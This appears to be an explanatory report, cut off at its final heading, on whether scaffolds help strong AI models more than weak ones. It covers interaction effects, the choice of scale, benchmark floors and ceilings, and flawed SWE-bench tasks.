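# Do scaffolds help strong AI models more than weak ones? Score scales, benchmark floors and ceilings, and unequal tuning

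## Scaffolds, scores and what it means to compare gains

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes a passage of text and produces a continuation. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or look anything up. A scaffold is the software around the model that carries out the actions the model writes down, returns the results as text and calls the model again. The model and the scaffold together make an agent. A new scaffold can change how many tasks an agent completes even when the model stays the same. Published studies disagree on whether strong or weak models benefit more, and some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure and express the benefit.

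*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines a scaffold as a system that leaves the model fixed, calls it repeatedly, keeps a record of what has happened so far and chooses later queries based on earlier answers. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) divide a scaffold into three procedures: one builds the text that the model receives at each turn, one executes the model's chosen action and records the outcome, and one decides when to stop. A scaffold may contain a command line, file-editing and search tools, a memory, standing instructions, a way of shortening long histories, voting among several answers, and limits on spending, according to *Just a Wrapper?* by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. Many writers call a scaffold a harness, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how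 loosely the field uses both words. An evaluation harness, by contrast, is the software that hands out test tasks and grades the results.

### One bug, two scaffolds

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example task in which a coding agent must fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The agent passes if the repaired system meets two tests, rejecting both an empty password and a null one, where the login request contains no password value.

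The simplest scaffold for such a job follows a pattern called ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model outputs a thought, such as that the code probably skips its check when the field is empty, and an action, such as a request to read the login file. The thought is only added to the text the model receives on the next turn, while the action makes the scaffold open the file and add its contents to that text as an observation. The model then outputs an edit and, a turn later, a request to run the tests. If the empty-password test passes but the null test fails, the failure becomes part of the model's input, so the model can output a second edit, run the tests again and submit.

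*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares ReAct with a more elaborate scaffold called Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one model takes three roles, each with its own prompt. The planner writes a short list of next steps but may not use tools or attempt an answer. The actor works through the list with the tools. The rater reviews the result and either accepts it or returns it with a reason, in which case the planner revises the list.

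Suppose the actor fixes the empty-field case of the login bug, forgets the null case and submits without running the tests. Under ReAct, the run would end there as a failure. If the rater notices the omission, it gives the agent another chance. But the rater is the same model with a different prompt, and if it judges login code poorly, it may accept the faulty fix or reject a correct one.

### From four scores to one interaction

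An agent benchmark is a set of such tasks with a fixed way of grading them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and a repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. The score is usually the share of attempts that succeed. It depends on both the model and the scaffold, as Anthropic points out, so measuring the scaffold's contribution takes at least two scores for the same model on the same tasks.

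The baseline score is the model's score under the simpler scaffold, or under none. The scaffold gain is the change in that model's score when another scaffold replaces the baseline. Interpreting either number requires knowing what the baseline was. Gundlach and colleagues used a general-purpose scaffold as their baseline, and they note that many of the alternatives would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. A gain can be negative. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites an experiment by Cho on models of two to three billion parameters (very small by current standards), in which a minimal scaffold could do worse than prompting the model directly.

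Comparing the gains of a strong model and a weak one requires four scores, one for each model with each of two scaffolds. The table uses Starace's results for two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks are 86 questions from the second difficulty level of GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each question three times.

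| | ReAct (baseline) | Planner-Actor-Rater | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 of 258 (31.4%) | 110 of 258 (42.6%) | +11.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 144 of 258 (55.8%) | 180 of 258 (69.8%) | +14.0 points |
| Opus minus Haiku | 24.4 points | 27.1 points | +2.7 points |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, the difference between the two gains:

interaction = (strong model's new score − its baseline) − (weak model's new score − its baseline)

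The interaction is positive if the strong model gained more from the scaffold, negative if the weak model did, and zero if both gained equally. The bottom row shows the same 2.7 points as the growth in Opus's lead over Haiku, from 24.4 points to 27.1. A positive interaction therefore also means that the gap between the models widened.

The scaffolds in this table did not have quite the same tools (ReAct had a full web browser, Planner-Actor-Rater a search tool and a text editor), so each gain reflects the difference in tools as well as the planning and rating. A software fault on the provider's side also spoiled 41 Haiku attempts and 43 Opus attempts under Planner-Actor-Rater, which the table counts as failures. When Starace leaves those attempts out, the gains rise to 19.3 and 27.9 points, and the interaction triples to 8.6.

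Researchers also report interactions in other forms. Wang and colleagues treat each score as the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a scaffold effect, an interaction specific to that pairing of model and scaffold, and run-to-run variation. In a table with two models and two scaffolds, each interaction is a quarter the size of the difference between the gains, so the 2.7 points above would appear as about 0.7.

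Other studies report how far a model's score spreads across several scaffolds. A wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that any scaffold helped, because it can come from one that lowered the score. On GAIA's easier first level, Haiku had the largest spread of the five models Starace tested, at 23 points. It scored 45.9% under both ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater, but only 22.6% under a third scaffold, which wrote a complete plan before starting. Findings about spread can also change with the pass mark. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models under seven scaffolds, higher-scoring models varied less from scaffold to scaffold when the pass mark was 0.8 (a rank correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted as a pass, that relationship almost disappeared (+0.16).

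### The two opposing claims

The argument that scaffolds help strong models more is that a scaffold mostly supplies opportunities, which a model must be able to use. A test report helps only a model that can work out what to change, and a plan helps only if it is sensible. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls elaborate scaffolds "capability amplifiers" on open-ended programming tasks, where it says only sufficiently capable models can exploit the extra machinery. Self-review is the clearest example. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), models reviewed and replaced their own steps, and the weakest model's replacements did more harm than good. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they introduced ReAct. On the two smaller versions of Google's PaLM model, ReAct prompting did worst of the four methods they tried. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning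 and acting from a few examples in a prompt. After further training on 3,000 worked examples, ReAct became the best of the four.

Those who expect weak models to gain more see the scaffold as a substitute for missing skill. A strong model will run the tests and think of the null password unprompted, so a rater that requires these things adds little. A weak model forgets them, and reminding it saves attempts that would otherwise fail. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) makes a similar argument from experiments in which capable models wrote scaffolds for a cheaper one. On this account, scaffolds help most where the model still makes correctable errors, because a stronger model makes fewer of them and the scaffold is more likely to disrupt what already works. Before collecting any data, Starace registered a similar prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Hu and colleagues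 agree about ordinary bug repair, where they think elaborate scaffolds mainly compensate for a model's weakness.

The same researchers hold both views, for different kinds of task. They also suggest that a model may be too weak to use a complicated scaffold or strong enough to manage without one, with the largest gains somewhere in between. If so, a study comparing a very weak model with a middling one will support the first claim, and a study comparing the middling one with a very strong one will support the second, even if neither study contains an error.

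### Why two measured gains can differ

An interaction in a table of scores does not by itself show that either claim is true. At least five things can produce one.

- The models may really respond differently, because one makes better use of the tools, plans and feedback, or because one had more need of them. This is the explanation that both claims are about.
- The analyst has chosen a scale. Gains in percentage points, in proportion to the baseline or as a share of the remaining failures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.
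- The benchmark may be too hard for one model or too easy for the other. A real improvement then barely shows in the score.
- Someone may have spent longer adjusting the scaffold to one model, so that the gains partly measure engineering time.
- Chance plays a part, since the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

An interaction is noisier than a single score because it combines four scores, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and equal in size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of one score. Starace's 95% intervals for the gains in the table run from about 2 to 20 points for Haiku and from about 6 to 22 for Opus. If the two gains are independent, the interaction's standard error is roughly 6 points, more than double the estimated interaction of 2.7 points. The table is therefore good evidence that both models gained, but almost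 no evidence about which gained more.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) propose running the same model in the same scaffold a second time as a check. In their tests on 45 hard bug repairs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run with nothing changed.

### Predicting what a cheap model could do

The question matters in practice because people often know how much a scaffold helped one model and want to know how much it would help another. A company may wonder whether a cheap model with a better scaffold could replace an expensive one. Someone assessing an open model, whose weights anyone can download, has to allow for scaffolds that others will build after the assessment. Gundlach and colleagues add the security concern that a leaked scaffold that works well with any model could improve many models at once.

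They also see consequences for the AI industry. Good scaffolds could narrow the gap between cheap and expensive models or, if expensive models gain more, concentrate the market further. They think concentration is more likely but concede that their data cannot show it.

Suppose an analyst knew both Opus scores in the table but only Haiku's baseline of 31.4%. Adding Opus's 14.0-point gain to that baseline predicts 45.3% for Haiku under the new scaffold. Opus also improved by a quarter of its own baseline, and raising Haiku's baseline by a quarter predicts 39.2%. Haiku actually scored 42.6%, between the two predictions. Opus therefore gained more points from the scaffold, but Haiku gained more relative to its baseline.

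## How the choice of scale can change which model gains more

The two forecasts for Haiku differed because one carried over a gain in percentage points and the other carried over a ratio. Those are two of at least four ways to express a scaffold gain.

In the table's formulas, p₀ is a model's baseline score and p₁ is its score with the new scaffold, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The table applies four formulas to two invented models. The scaffold raises the weak model's score from 10% to 20% and the strong model's from 60% to 75%.

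| Scale | Formula | Weak model | Strong model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | p₁ − p₀ | 10 points | 15 points | Strong |
| Relative gain | p₁ / p₀ | 2.0 | 1.25 | Weak |
| Share of failures removed | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | 11.1% | 37.5% | Strong |
| Log-odds gain | ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) | 0.81 | 0.69 | Weak |

Odds are successes divided by failures. The weak model's odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the strong model's from 1.5 to 3, a factor of 2. The natural logarithms of those factors are 0.81 and 0.69.

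Suppose an analyst knows only the weak model's result and assumes that the strong model will gain equally. The analyst's prediction for the strong model then depends on the scale. It is 70% if the two models have equal absolute gains, 64% if the same share of each model's failures is removed, and 77% if their log-odds gains are equal. If their relative gains are equal, the prediction is an impossible 120%.

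When two models gain the same number of points, the one that started lower always has the larger relative gain, while the other always removes a larger share of its failures. On the log-odds scale, a point counts for more near 0% or 100% than in the middle. If the strong model had gone from 80% to 90%, the two would have tied on absolute and log-odds gain, but the weak model would still have led on relative gain (2.0 against 1.13) and the strong one on failures removed (50% against 11.1%).

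Log-odds gain combines relative gain and the share of failures removed. Dividing the relative gain by the share of failures that remain gives the factor by which the odds rose, which is 2.0/0.889 = 2.25 for the weak model and 1.25/0.625 = 2 for the strong one. The log-odds gain therefore depends mostly on the relative gain when a model fails almost everything, and on the share of failures removed when it succeeds at almost everything.

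### Which number suits which decision

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks a month, and the new scaffold helps the weak model finish 100 more of them and the strong model 150 more. If the company values each finished task equally, it should compare these absolute gains.

Relative gain matters when tasks are unlimited but the budget is not. An agent that hunts for software bugs, with an automatic check to discard false reports, can make as many attempts as its owner will pay for. Under the new scaffold, the weak model finds twice as many bugs per hundred attempts, so the cost per bug rises only if the price of an attempt more than doubles. The strong model finds 25% more, so its cost per bug rises if the price of an attempt goes up by more than 25%.

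If staff have to repair every failed task by hand, their workload falls by the share of failures the scaffold removes. Out of 1,000 tasks, the strong model's failures drop from 400 to 250, and the weak model's from 900 to 800.

Log-odds gain is mainly useful for estimating how much a scaffold shifted a model's underlying ability, which requires an explicit assumption about how ability turns into a score. It doesn't correspond to a count of tasks or failures.

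### Normalized gain in physics teaching

*SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much agents benefit from written instructions for particular kinds of task, reports the share of failures removed as "normalized gain". It takes the measure from *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998), a survey of 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. Hake tested each class on mechanics concepts before and after the course, and divided the gain in its average score by the largest gain it could have made. Normalized gain averaged 0.23 in the 14 traditional courses and 0.48 in the 48 courses where students worked actively on problems, with immediate feedback from classmates or instructors.

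Hake had an empirical reason for dividing the raw gain by the number of points a class could still gain. Raw gain had a correlation of −0.49 with the score before the course, so classes that started with higher scores tended to gain fewer points. Normalized gain had a correlation of only +0.02 with that score, so it allowed comparisons between classes with very different starting points, at least in these courses.

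Normalized gain is also unaffected by random guessing on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a class knows 10% of the answers before a course and 20% afterwards, and guesses the rest from five options, so that it scores about 28% and 36%. Guessing lowers the relative gain from 2.0 to 1.29 but leaves the share of failures removed at 11.1%, because it cuts failures before and after the course by the same proportion. Hake warns that real students can score below the guessing rate because the wrong answers on this test are so tempting.

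There is no reason to expect Hake's near-zero correlation in other settings. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) also compares agents with and without written skills, and scores their work under a loose rule and a strict one. Under the loose rule, every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points, and gains correlated moderately with the baseline (0.45). Under the strict rule, gains ranged from 5.8 to 19.2 points and rose steeply with the baseline (correlation 0.97). Dividing the strict-rule gains by the room left for improvement would strengthen the dependence on the baseline, because the models with the largest gains also had the least room.

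Choosing a pass rule is also a choice of scale, and it can produce this pattern even when a scaffold helps every model equally. If an agent must pass all five of a task's independent checks, raising a weak model's chance on each check from 60% to 70% lifts its pass rate on the whole task from 8% to 17%. The same ten-point rise from 80% to 90% lifts a strong model's pass rate from 33% to 59%.

The overall gain also depends on whether an evaluator averages the models' gains or their scores. In the invented example, the two models removed 11.1% and 37.5% of their failures, an average of 24.3%. Averaging the scores first gives a rise from 35% to 47.5%, which removes only 19.2% of the failures. *SkillsBench* calculates the gain for each combination of model and scaffold before averaging, and notes that the result can differ from a calculation on the average pass rates. *Formative experience for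 intensive instruction physics courses* (2025) reports a similar discrepancy between a class's normalized gain and the mean of its students' individual gains. It treats the class figure as purely descriptive, because a significance test needs more than one number per group. An evaluator of agents can get more numbers by repeatedly resampling the tasks and recalculating the gain.

The measure also works badly for losses. A model that falls from 90% to 45% has a normalized gain of −450%, while one that falls from 10% to 5% has a gain of −5.6%, although both lost half their successes. At a baseline of 100% there are no failures to remove, so the formula divides by zero.

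### Is log-odds the natural scale?

Gundlach and colleagues, who use log-odds to analyze leaderboard data, argue that a rise from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in capability than a one-point rise near the middle of the scale. In log-odds, the rise from 94% to 95% is nearly five times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding a log-odds gain to a baseline never predicts a score below 0% or above 100%. A log-odds gain is also the same size whether the analyst counts successes or failures, unlike a relative gain.

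Log-odds are convenient in these ways, but they measure ability only if a model's chance of solving a task follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. This assumption is common in the item response models used in educational testing. If it holds, a scaffold that adds the same amount to two models' ability also adds the same amount to their log-odds on any given task.

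Other S-shaped curves are just as plausible as the logistic. One is the probit curve, which comes from the normal distribution and is hard to tell apart from the logistic in data. The choice between them can still decide which model gains more when the two gains are close. In the invented example, the weak model also gained slightly more on the probit scale, 0.44 against 0.42. But if the strong model had reached 76% instead of 75%, it would have gained more on the probit scale (0.45 against 0.44) and less on log-odds (0.75 against 0.81).

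Some scaffold improvements need not follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose the old scaffold loses one in five finished answers to a software fault. Fixing the fault multiplies every model's score by 1.25, so a model at 10% rises to 12.5% and one at 60% rises to 75%. Suppose instead that a new scaffold gives the agent a second chance that rescues a quarter of its failures, whichever model it uses. The same two models then rise to 32.5% and 70%. Each improvement applies the same rule to both models, but in percentage points the bug fix appears to help the strong model much more and the second chance the weak one. Log-odds would also show unequal gains in both cases.

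Even if the logistic assumption is true of each task, it can fail for a benchmark's overall score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest. A scaffold that raises its log-odds by 1 on every task lifts the overall score from 25.5% to 37.9%, a log-odds gain of only 0.58. Another model with a 50% chance on every task would show the full gain of 1. The scaffold would then seem to help the second model more, even though it raised both models' log-odds equally on every task.

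Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each count, but the result then depends on the number of tasks in the benchmark. With this correction, a rise from 0% to 10% is a log-odds gain of 2.5 on a benchmark of 50 tasks and 4.7 on one of 500. Comparisons that include a model with no successes can therefore depend on a technical choice that few readers will notice.

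Psychologists have had the same argument about memory tests and reaction times. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) warn that equal effects on the log-odds scale do not make the patterns on other plausible scales less valid. Log-odds are a sensible default for scores well away from 0% and 100%, but a claim about ability that holds only on that scale depends on the logistic assumption.

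### Interaction terms in logistic regressions

Many researchers use log-odds without choosing them deliberately, because logistic regression is the standard way to analyse pass-or-fail results. For two models and two scaffolds, the regression is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × strong + b₂ × scaffold + b₁₂ × strong × scaffold

The variable "strong" is 1 for the strong model and 0 for the weak one, and "scaffold" is 1 for the new scaffold and 0 for the baseline. The coefficient b₂ is the weak model's log-odds gain, and b₁₂ is the strong model's log-odds gain minus the weak model's. In the invented example, b₂ is 0.81 and b₁₂ is −0.12. The negative b₁₂ suggests that the weak model gained more, although the strong model's score rose by 5 points more.

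Ai and Norton (2003) drew economists' attention to this problem in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*. They showed that the interaction in probabilities can have the opposite sign from the coefficient, and that the significance test in standard software does not apply to it. To find that interaction, an analyst has to convert all four predictions back to percentages and take the difference between the two gains. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, report that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly. The exponential of the coefficient is not a simple comparison either, because it is a ratio of two odds ratios, which in the invented example is 2/2.25, or 0.89.

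Even when the interaction coefficient is exactly zero, the models' gains in percentage points still differ. If both models in the example gained 0.81 in log-odds, the strong one would rise from 60% to 77.1%, a gain of 17.1 points compared with the weak model's 10, only because the logistic curve is steeper in that range.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" and distinguishes it from a "conceptual" one, in which one factor really changes the effect of another. Its example is a school that texts parents when a child misses homework. The text cannot raise the chance of an A for a pupil who would get one anyway, so a study of grades should count it as useless for that pupil. It may still make the pupil work harder, so a study of how involved pupils are in the class should not count it as useless. Data Colada therefore recommends probabilities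 for practical questions and the regression coefficient for questions about underlying causes.

The same division applies to scaffolds. The coefficient is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether stronger models make better use of a planning step than to a company that only wants more finished tasks. But it isolates a conceptual interaction only if the logistic curve is correct, and the probit comparison shows that a small coefficient can easily change sign under another curve.

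Economists have not agreed on a single replacement. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, argues that tests of these effects are not necessarily informative and proposes ways of examining them without statistical tests. According to Data Colada, Greene prefers plotting the effect across the whole range to averaging it, because an average can hide large effects of opposite sign. Gelman (2013), answering a reader's question about Ai and Norton, wrote that no single summary fully describes a nonlinear model. If a study of scaffolds published all four scores and the number of attempts behind each, readers could calculate whichever gain they need.

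### Differences that rescaling can remove

Only some interactions depend on the choice of scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the difference with an imaginary memory experiment. People recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. The experiment measures how often people answer correctly, but the theory concerns the quality of the information in memory, so the larger drop does not by itself show faster forgetting. Loftus drew four curves linking the two, and on all of them better information led to more correct answers. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one made it disappear and one reversed it.

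Wagenmakers and colleagues give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, even though both increases are 10 km/h.

They call an interaction removable if some order-preserving rescaling can make it disappear. Such a rescaling keeps higher scores higher but can change the distances between them. All four measures of scaffold gain amount to comparing distances after a rescaling of this kind. Absolute gain uses p itself, relative gain uses ln p, the share of failures removed uses −ln(1 − p), and log-odds gain uses ln(p/(1 − p)). In the invented example, a scale that widened the interval between 10% and 20% by half would make the two gains equal, and widening it further would put the weak model ahead.

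If a scaffold helps one model and hurts the other, the model it helps gains more on every order-preserving scale. Suppose the scaffold takes the weak model from 20% to 15% and the strong model from 60% to 70%. Every such scale keeps 15% below 20% and 70% above 60%, so the weak model's gain is negative and the strong model's is positive. The choice of scale also can't change which model gains more when the scaffold lifts the weak model above the strong one. If the weak model rises from 50% to 70% and the strong one from 60% to 65%, the strong model's whole gain lies inside the range the weak model covered, so the weak model gains more on every such scale.

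Real scaffolds sometimes help some models and hurt others. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one called HF Open Deep Research improved some models' scores and lowered others'. Chance can produce the same pattern, though. If a scaffold has no effect and two models' scores vary independently, the scores will still move in opposite directions about half the time. Evidence of opposite effects is convincing only if one model's gain and the other's loss are each too large to be noise.

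Wagenmakers and colleagues classify a case as borderline when one model gains and the other does not change at all. A change of zero stays zero on every scale, so in principle no rescaling can remove the difference. But a researcher can rarely show that a gain is exactly zero, and a test that is far too hard or too easy will miss a small gain.

With three or more models and scaffolds, the order of the scores can sometimes rule out equal gains even without a crossover. Loftus illustrates this with a table of invented scores, shown below with the labels changed to models and scaffolds.

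| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Scaffold C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Middling model | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Strong model | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Every model improves from scaffold A to B to C, and the models rank in the same order with each scaffold. If some scale made the gains equal for all three models, each score on it would be the sum of a model's part and a scaffold's part. The strong model with B beats the middling model with C (70% against 65%), so strong + B > middling + C. The middling model with A beats the weak model with B (45% against 35%), so middling + A > weak + B. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives strong + A > weak + C. But the strong model with A scored 50% and the weak model with C scored 55%, so no order-preserving scale can make the gains equal.

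Knowing only which way the curve bends can also help. Loftus shows that if equal improvements in ability add fewer and fewer points as scores rise, a strong model that gains at least as many points as a weak one must have gained more in ability. A logistic curve behaves this way above 50%. Below 50% it bends the other way, so a weak model that gains at least as many points as a strong one must have gained more in ability. The invented example has one model on each side of 50%, so neither rule applies.

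Few psychologists seem to be aware of this. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of one journal on ageing and classed only four as non-removable. When they gave 100 students and academics an example of a removable interaction, only four recognised it. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to statements about the measured scores themselves. We can say that Opus gained more points than Haiku, but the claim that Opus made better use of the scaffold needs more support.

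An evaluator can check whether a result depends on the scale by trying several plausible scales and seeing whether the same model gains more on all of them. Another option is to match the starting points. If the evaluator gives the weak model easier tasks, so that both models begin at 40%, the one that finishes higher has gained more on every order-preserving scale. However, the two models are then working on different tasks, and the scaffold may suit one set better. The evaluator should also choose the tasks from one set of runs and measure the baselines in another, because scores on tasks chosen for unusually good or bad results tend to move back towards the average.

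## How benchmark floors and ceilings hide gains

Every scale starts from the scores that a benchmark produces. If the tasks are much too hard or much too easy for a model, its score hardly moves even when a scaffold helps a lot. The Rasch model, the simplest of the item response models that assume a logistic curve, gives a way to calculate how much of the gain disappears. With θ for a language model's ability and β for a task's difficulty, its formula is:

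P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each extra point of ability multiplies its odds of success by e (about 2.72). *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to coding agents. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of a language model score and a scaffold score, so a better scaffold adds the same amount to every model's ability.

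Suppose a new scaffold adds 1 to the ability of three models, each working on tasks of a single difficulty.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 points |

If a weak model starts at 2% and a strong one at 50%, the scaffold seems to help the strong model about seven times as much. On an easier benchmark, where the weak model starts at 50% and the strong one at 95%, the scaffold seems to help the weak model about seven times as much. Scaffolds therefore tend to look more helpful for strong models on hard benchmarks and for weak models on easy ones.

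A benchmark can have both floor and ceiling effects even when the average score is near 50%. If half the tasks are trivial (difficulty −6) and half are hopeless (difficulty +6), a model of ability 0 solves 99.8% of the first half and 0.2% of the second, which averages 50%. Raising its ability to 1 lifts those rates to 99.9% and 0.7%, and the average to 50.3%. On 500 tasks, that gain is one or two extra successes. Converting the average to log-odds still hides the gain, because the log-odds rise by only about 0.01. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that pooling easy and hard tasks can also make smooth progress look like a sudden jump, and recommends analysing results by difficulty.

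### What puts a model on the floor

Graders create a floor when they give credit only for complete success, as in the earlier example of a task with five checks. The more steps a task has, the closer scores fall to zero. If a task takes 20 independent steps and a scaffold raises a weak model's reliability from 80% to 85% per step, its success rate on whole tasks rises only from 1.2% to 3.9%.

Requiring an agent to succeed several times in a row has the same effect. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. In two of the hardest areas, identifying ions by chemical tests and working out molecular structures from spectra, the chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

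Small samples can also hide gains near the floor. A model with no successes in 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, since a model with a rate of 5.8% would fail all 50 attempts one time in twenty. If a scaffold raised a model's true rate from 1% to 5%, the model would still have an 8% chance of failing all 50 attempts with the scaffold. If a model had no successes in 500 attempts, the upper limit would fall to about 0.6%.

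### A small model on AppWorld

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate nine simulated applications. The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. The scaffold calls the same model in three roles: one shortens the history while preserving essential data such as passwords, one proposes the next piece of code, and one corrects that code without seeing the history.

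At full precision, the success rate rose from 5.4% (9 tasks) to 8.9% (15 tasks). In a compressed version of the model, which left room for a longer history, it rose from 3.0% (5 tasks) to 5.9% (10 tasks). McClendon and colleagues describe the baseline as the raw model, but it already ran in a ReAct-style scaffold supplied with AppWorld, so the gains measure what the extra roles added to an existing agent.

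At full precision, all of the gain came from the easiest of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, where success rose from 15.8% to 26.3%. The model solved no tasks on the two harder levels with either scaffold. Those levels make up about two-thirds of the tasks, so a 10.5-point gain on the easiest level became a 3.6-point gain overall.

The scaffold may have brought the agent closer to success on some tasks it still failed. In the compressed version, failures caused mainly by wrongly formatted requests to the applications fell from 29 to 15, while those caused mainly by poor planning rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues think that fixing the mechanical errors exposed the model's weaker planning. A pass-or-fail score would not show that progress. But another language model, GPT-4o, classified the failures, and people did not check its labels.

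The study can't show whether a stronger model would have gained more. GPT-4o scored 48.8% in AppWorld's original evaluation. If the new scaffold raised its log-odds by 0.55, as it did for Qwen at full precision, GPT-4o would reach 62.3%, a gain of 13.5 points compared with Qwen's 3.6.

Even Qwen's gain is uncertain. The 95% intervals for its full-precision scores run from 2.8% to 9.9% before and from 5.5% to 14.2% after. The 5.4% baseline may also have been unusually low. McClendon and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which the same model, without that study's added memory, averaged 15.0% over four attempts per task. They attribute the difference to the repeated attempts, but averaging several attempts does not raise the expected score. Counting a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds does raise it, and by that measure the model in Cao's study scored 32.9%. The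 gap between 5.4% and 15.0% more likely comes from settings such as the room for history, the prompts or how the model picks each word. With Cao's settings, the model would have started further from the floor.

### Ceilings below 100%

Easy tasks create the simplest kind of ceiling. When Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents closely guided tasks in molecular simulation and surface construction, the best combinations of model and scaffold came close to the maximum score, which left little room for either of the two scaffolds to outperform the other. Across all tasks, they attribute 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold and 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. The 1.5% figure depends on which two scaffolds they compared and how much room the tasks left for the scaffolds' scores to differ.

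A benchmark can also have a ceiling well below 100% if its tests reject correct work. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

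In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was missing from the task description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs.

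If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Such a ceiling distorts log-odds gains even when scores are well below 100%. In the table, two invented models each gain 0.75 in log-odds on the sound tasks and never pass a flawed one.

| | Sound tasks | All 500 tasks | Gain on all tasks | Log-odds gain on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20.0% → 34.5% | 16.7% → 28.9% | 12.2 points | 0.70 |
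| Strong model | 90.0% → 95.0% | 75.2% → 79.4% | 4.2 points | 0.24 |

Across the whole benchmark, the weak model appears to gain almost three times as much in log-odds as the strong model. The strong model's score of 75.2% would give an analyst no obvious reason to suspect a ceiling.

Models sometimes pass flawed tasks because the answers were in their training data. SWE-bench's bug reports and repairs are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the benchmark's tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained information about that parameter from a later version of the software. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced some repairs or task details from memory. A scaffold can add little on a task whose answer the model has memorized,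 so strong models may show smaller gains if they have memorized more of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249.

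Using the lower count of broken tasks, an agent that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score at most 72.6%. The best agent scored 80.3%, so it passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete repairs could pass, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The share of broken tasks therefore doesn't set the same ceiling for every model, and lenient tests can make a scaffold look better than it is. The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified would have missed most lenient tests because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

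### The debate over sudden abilities

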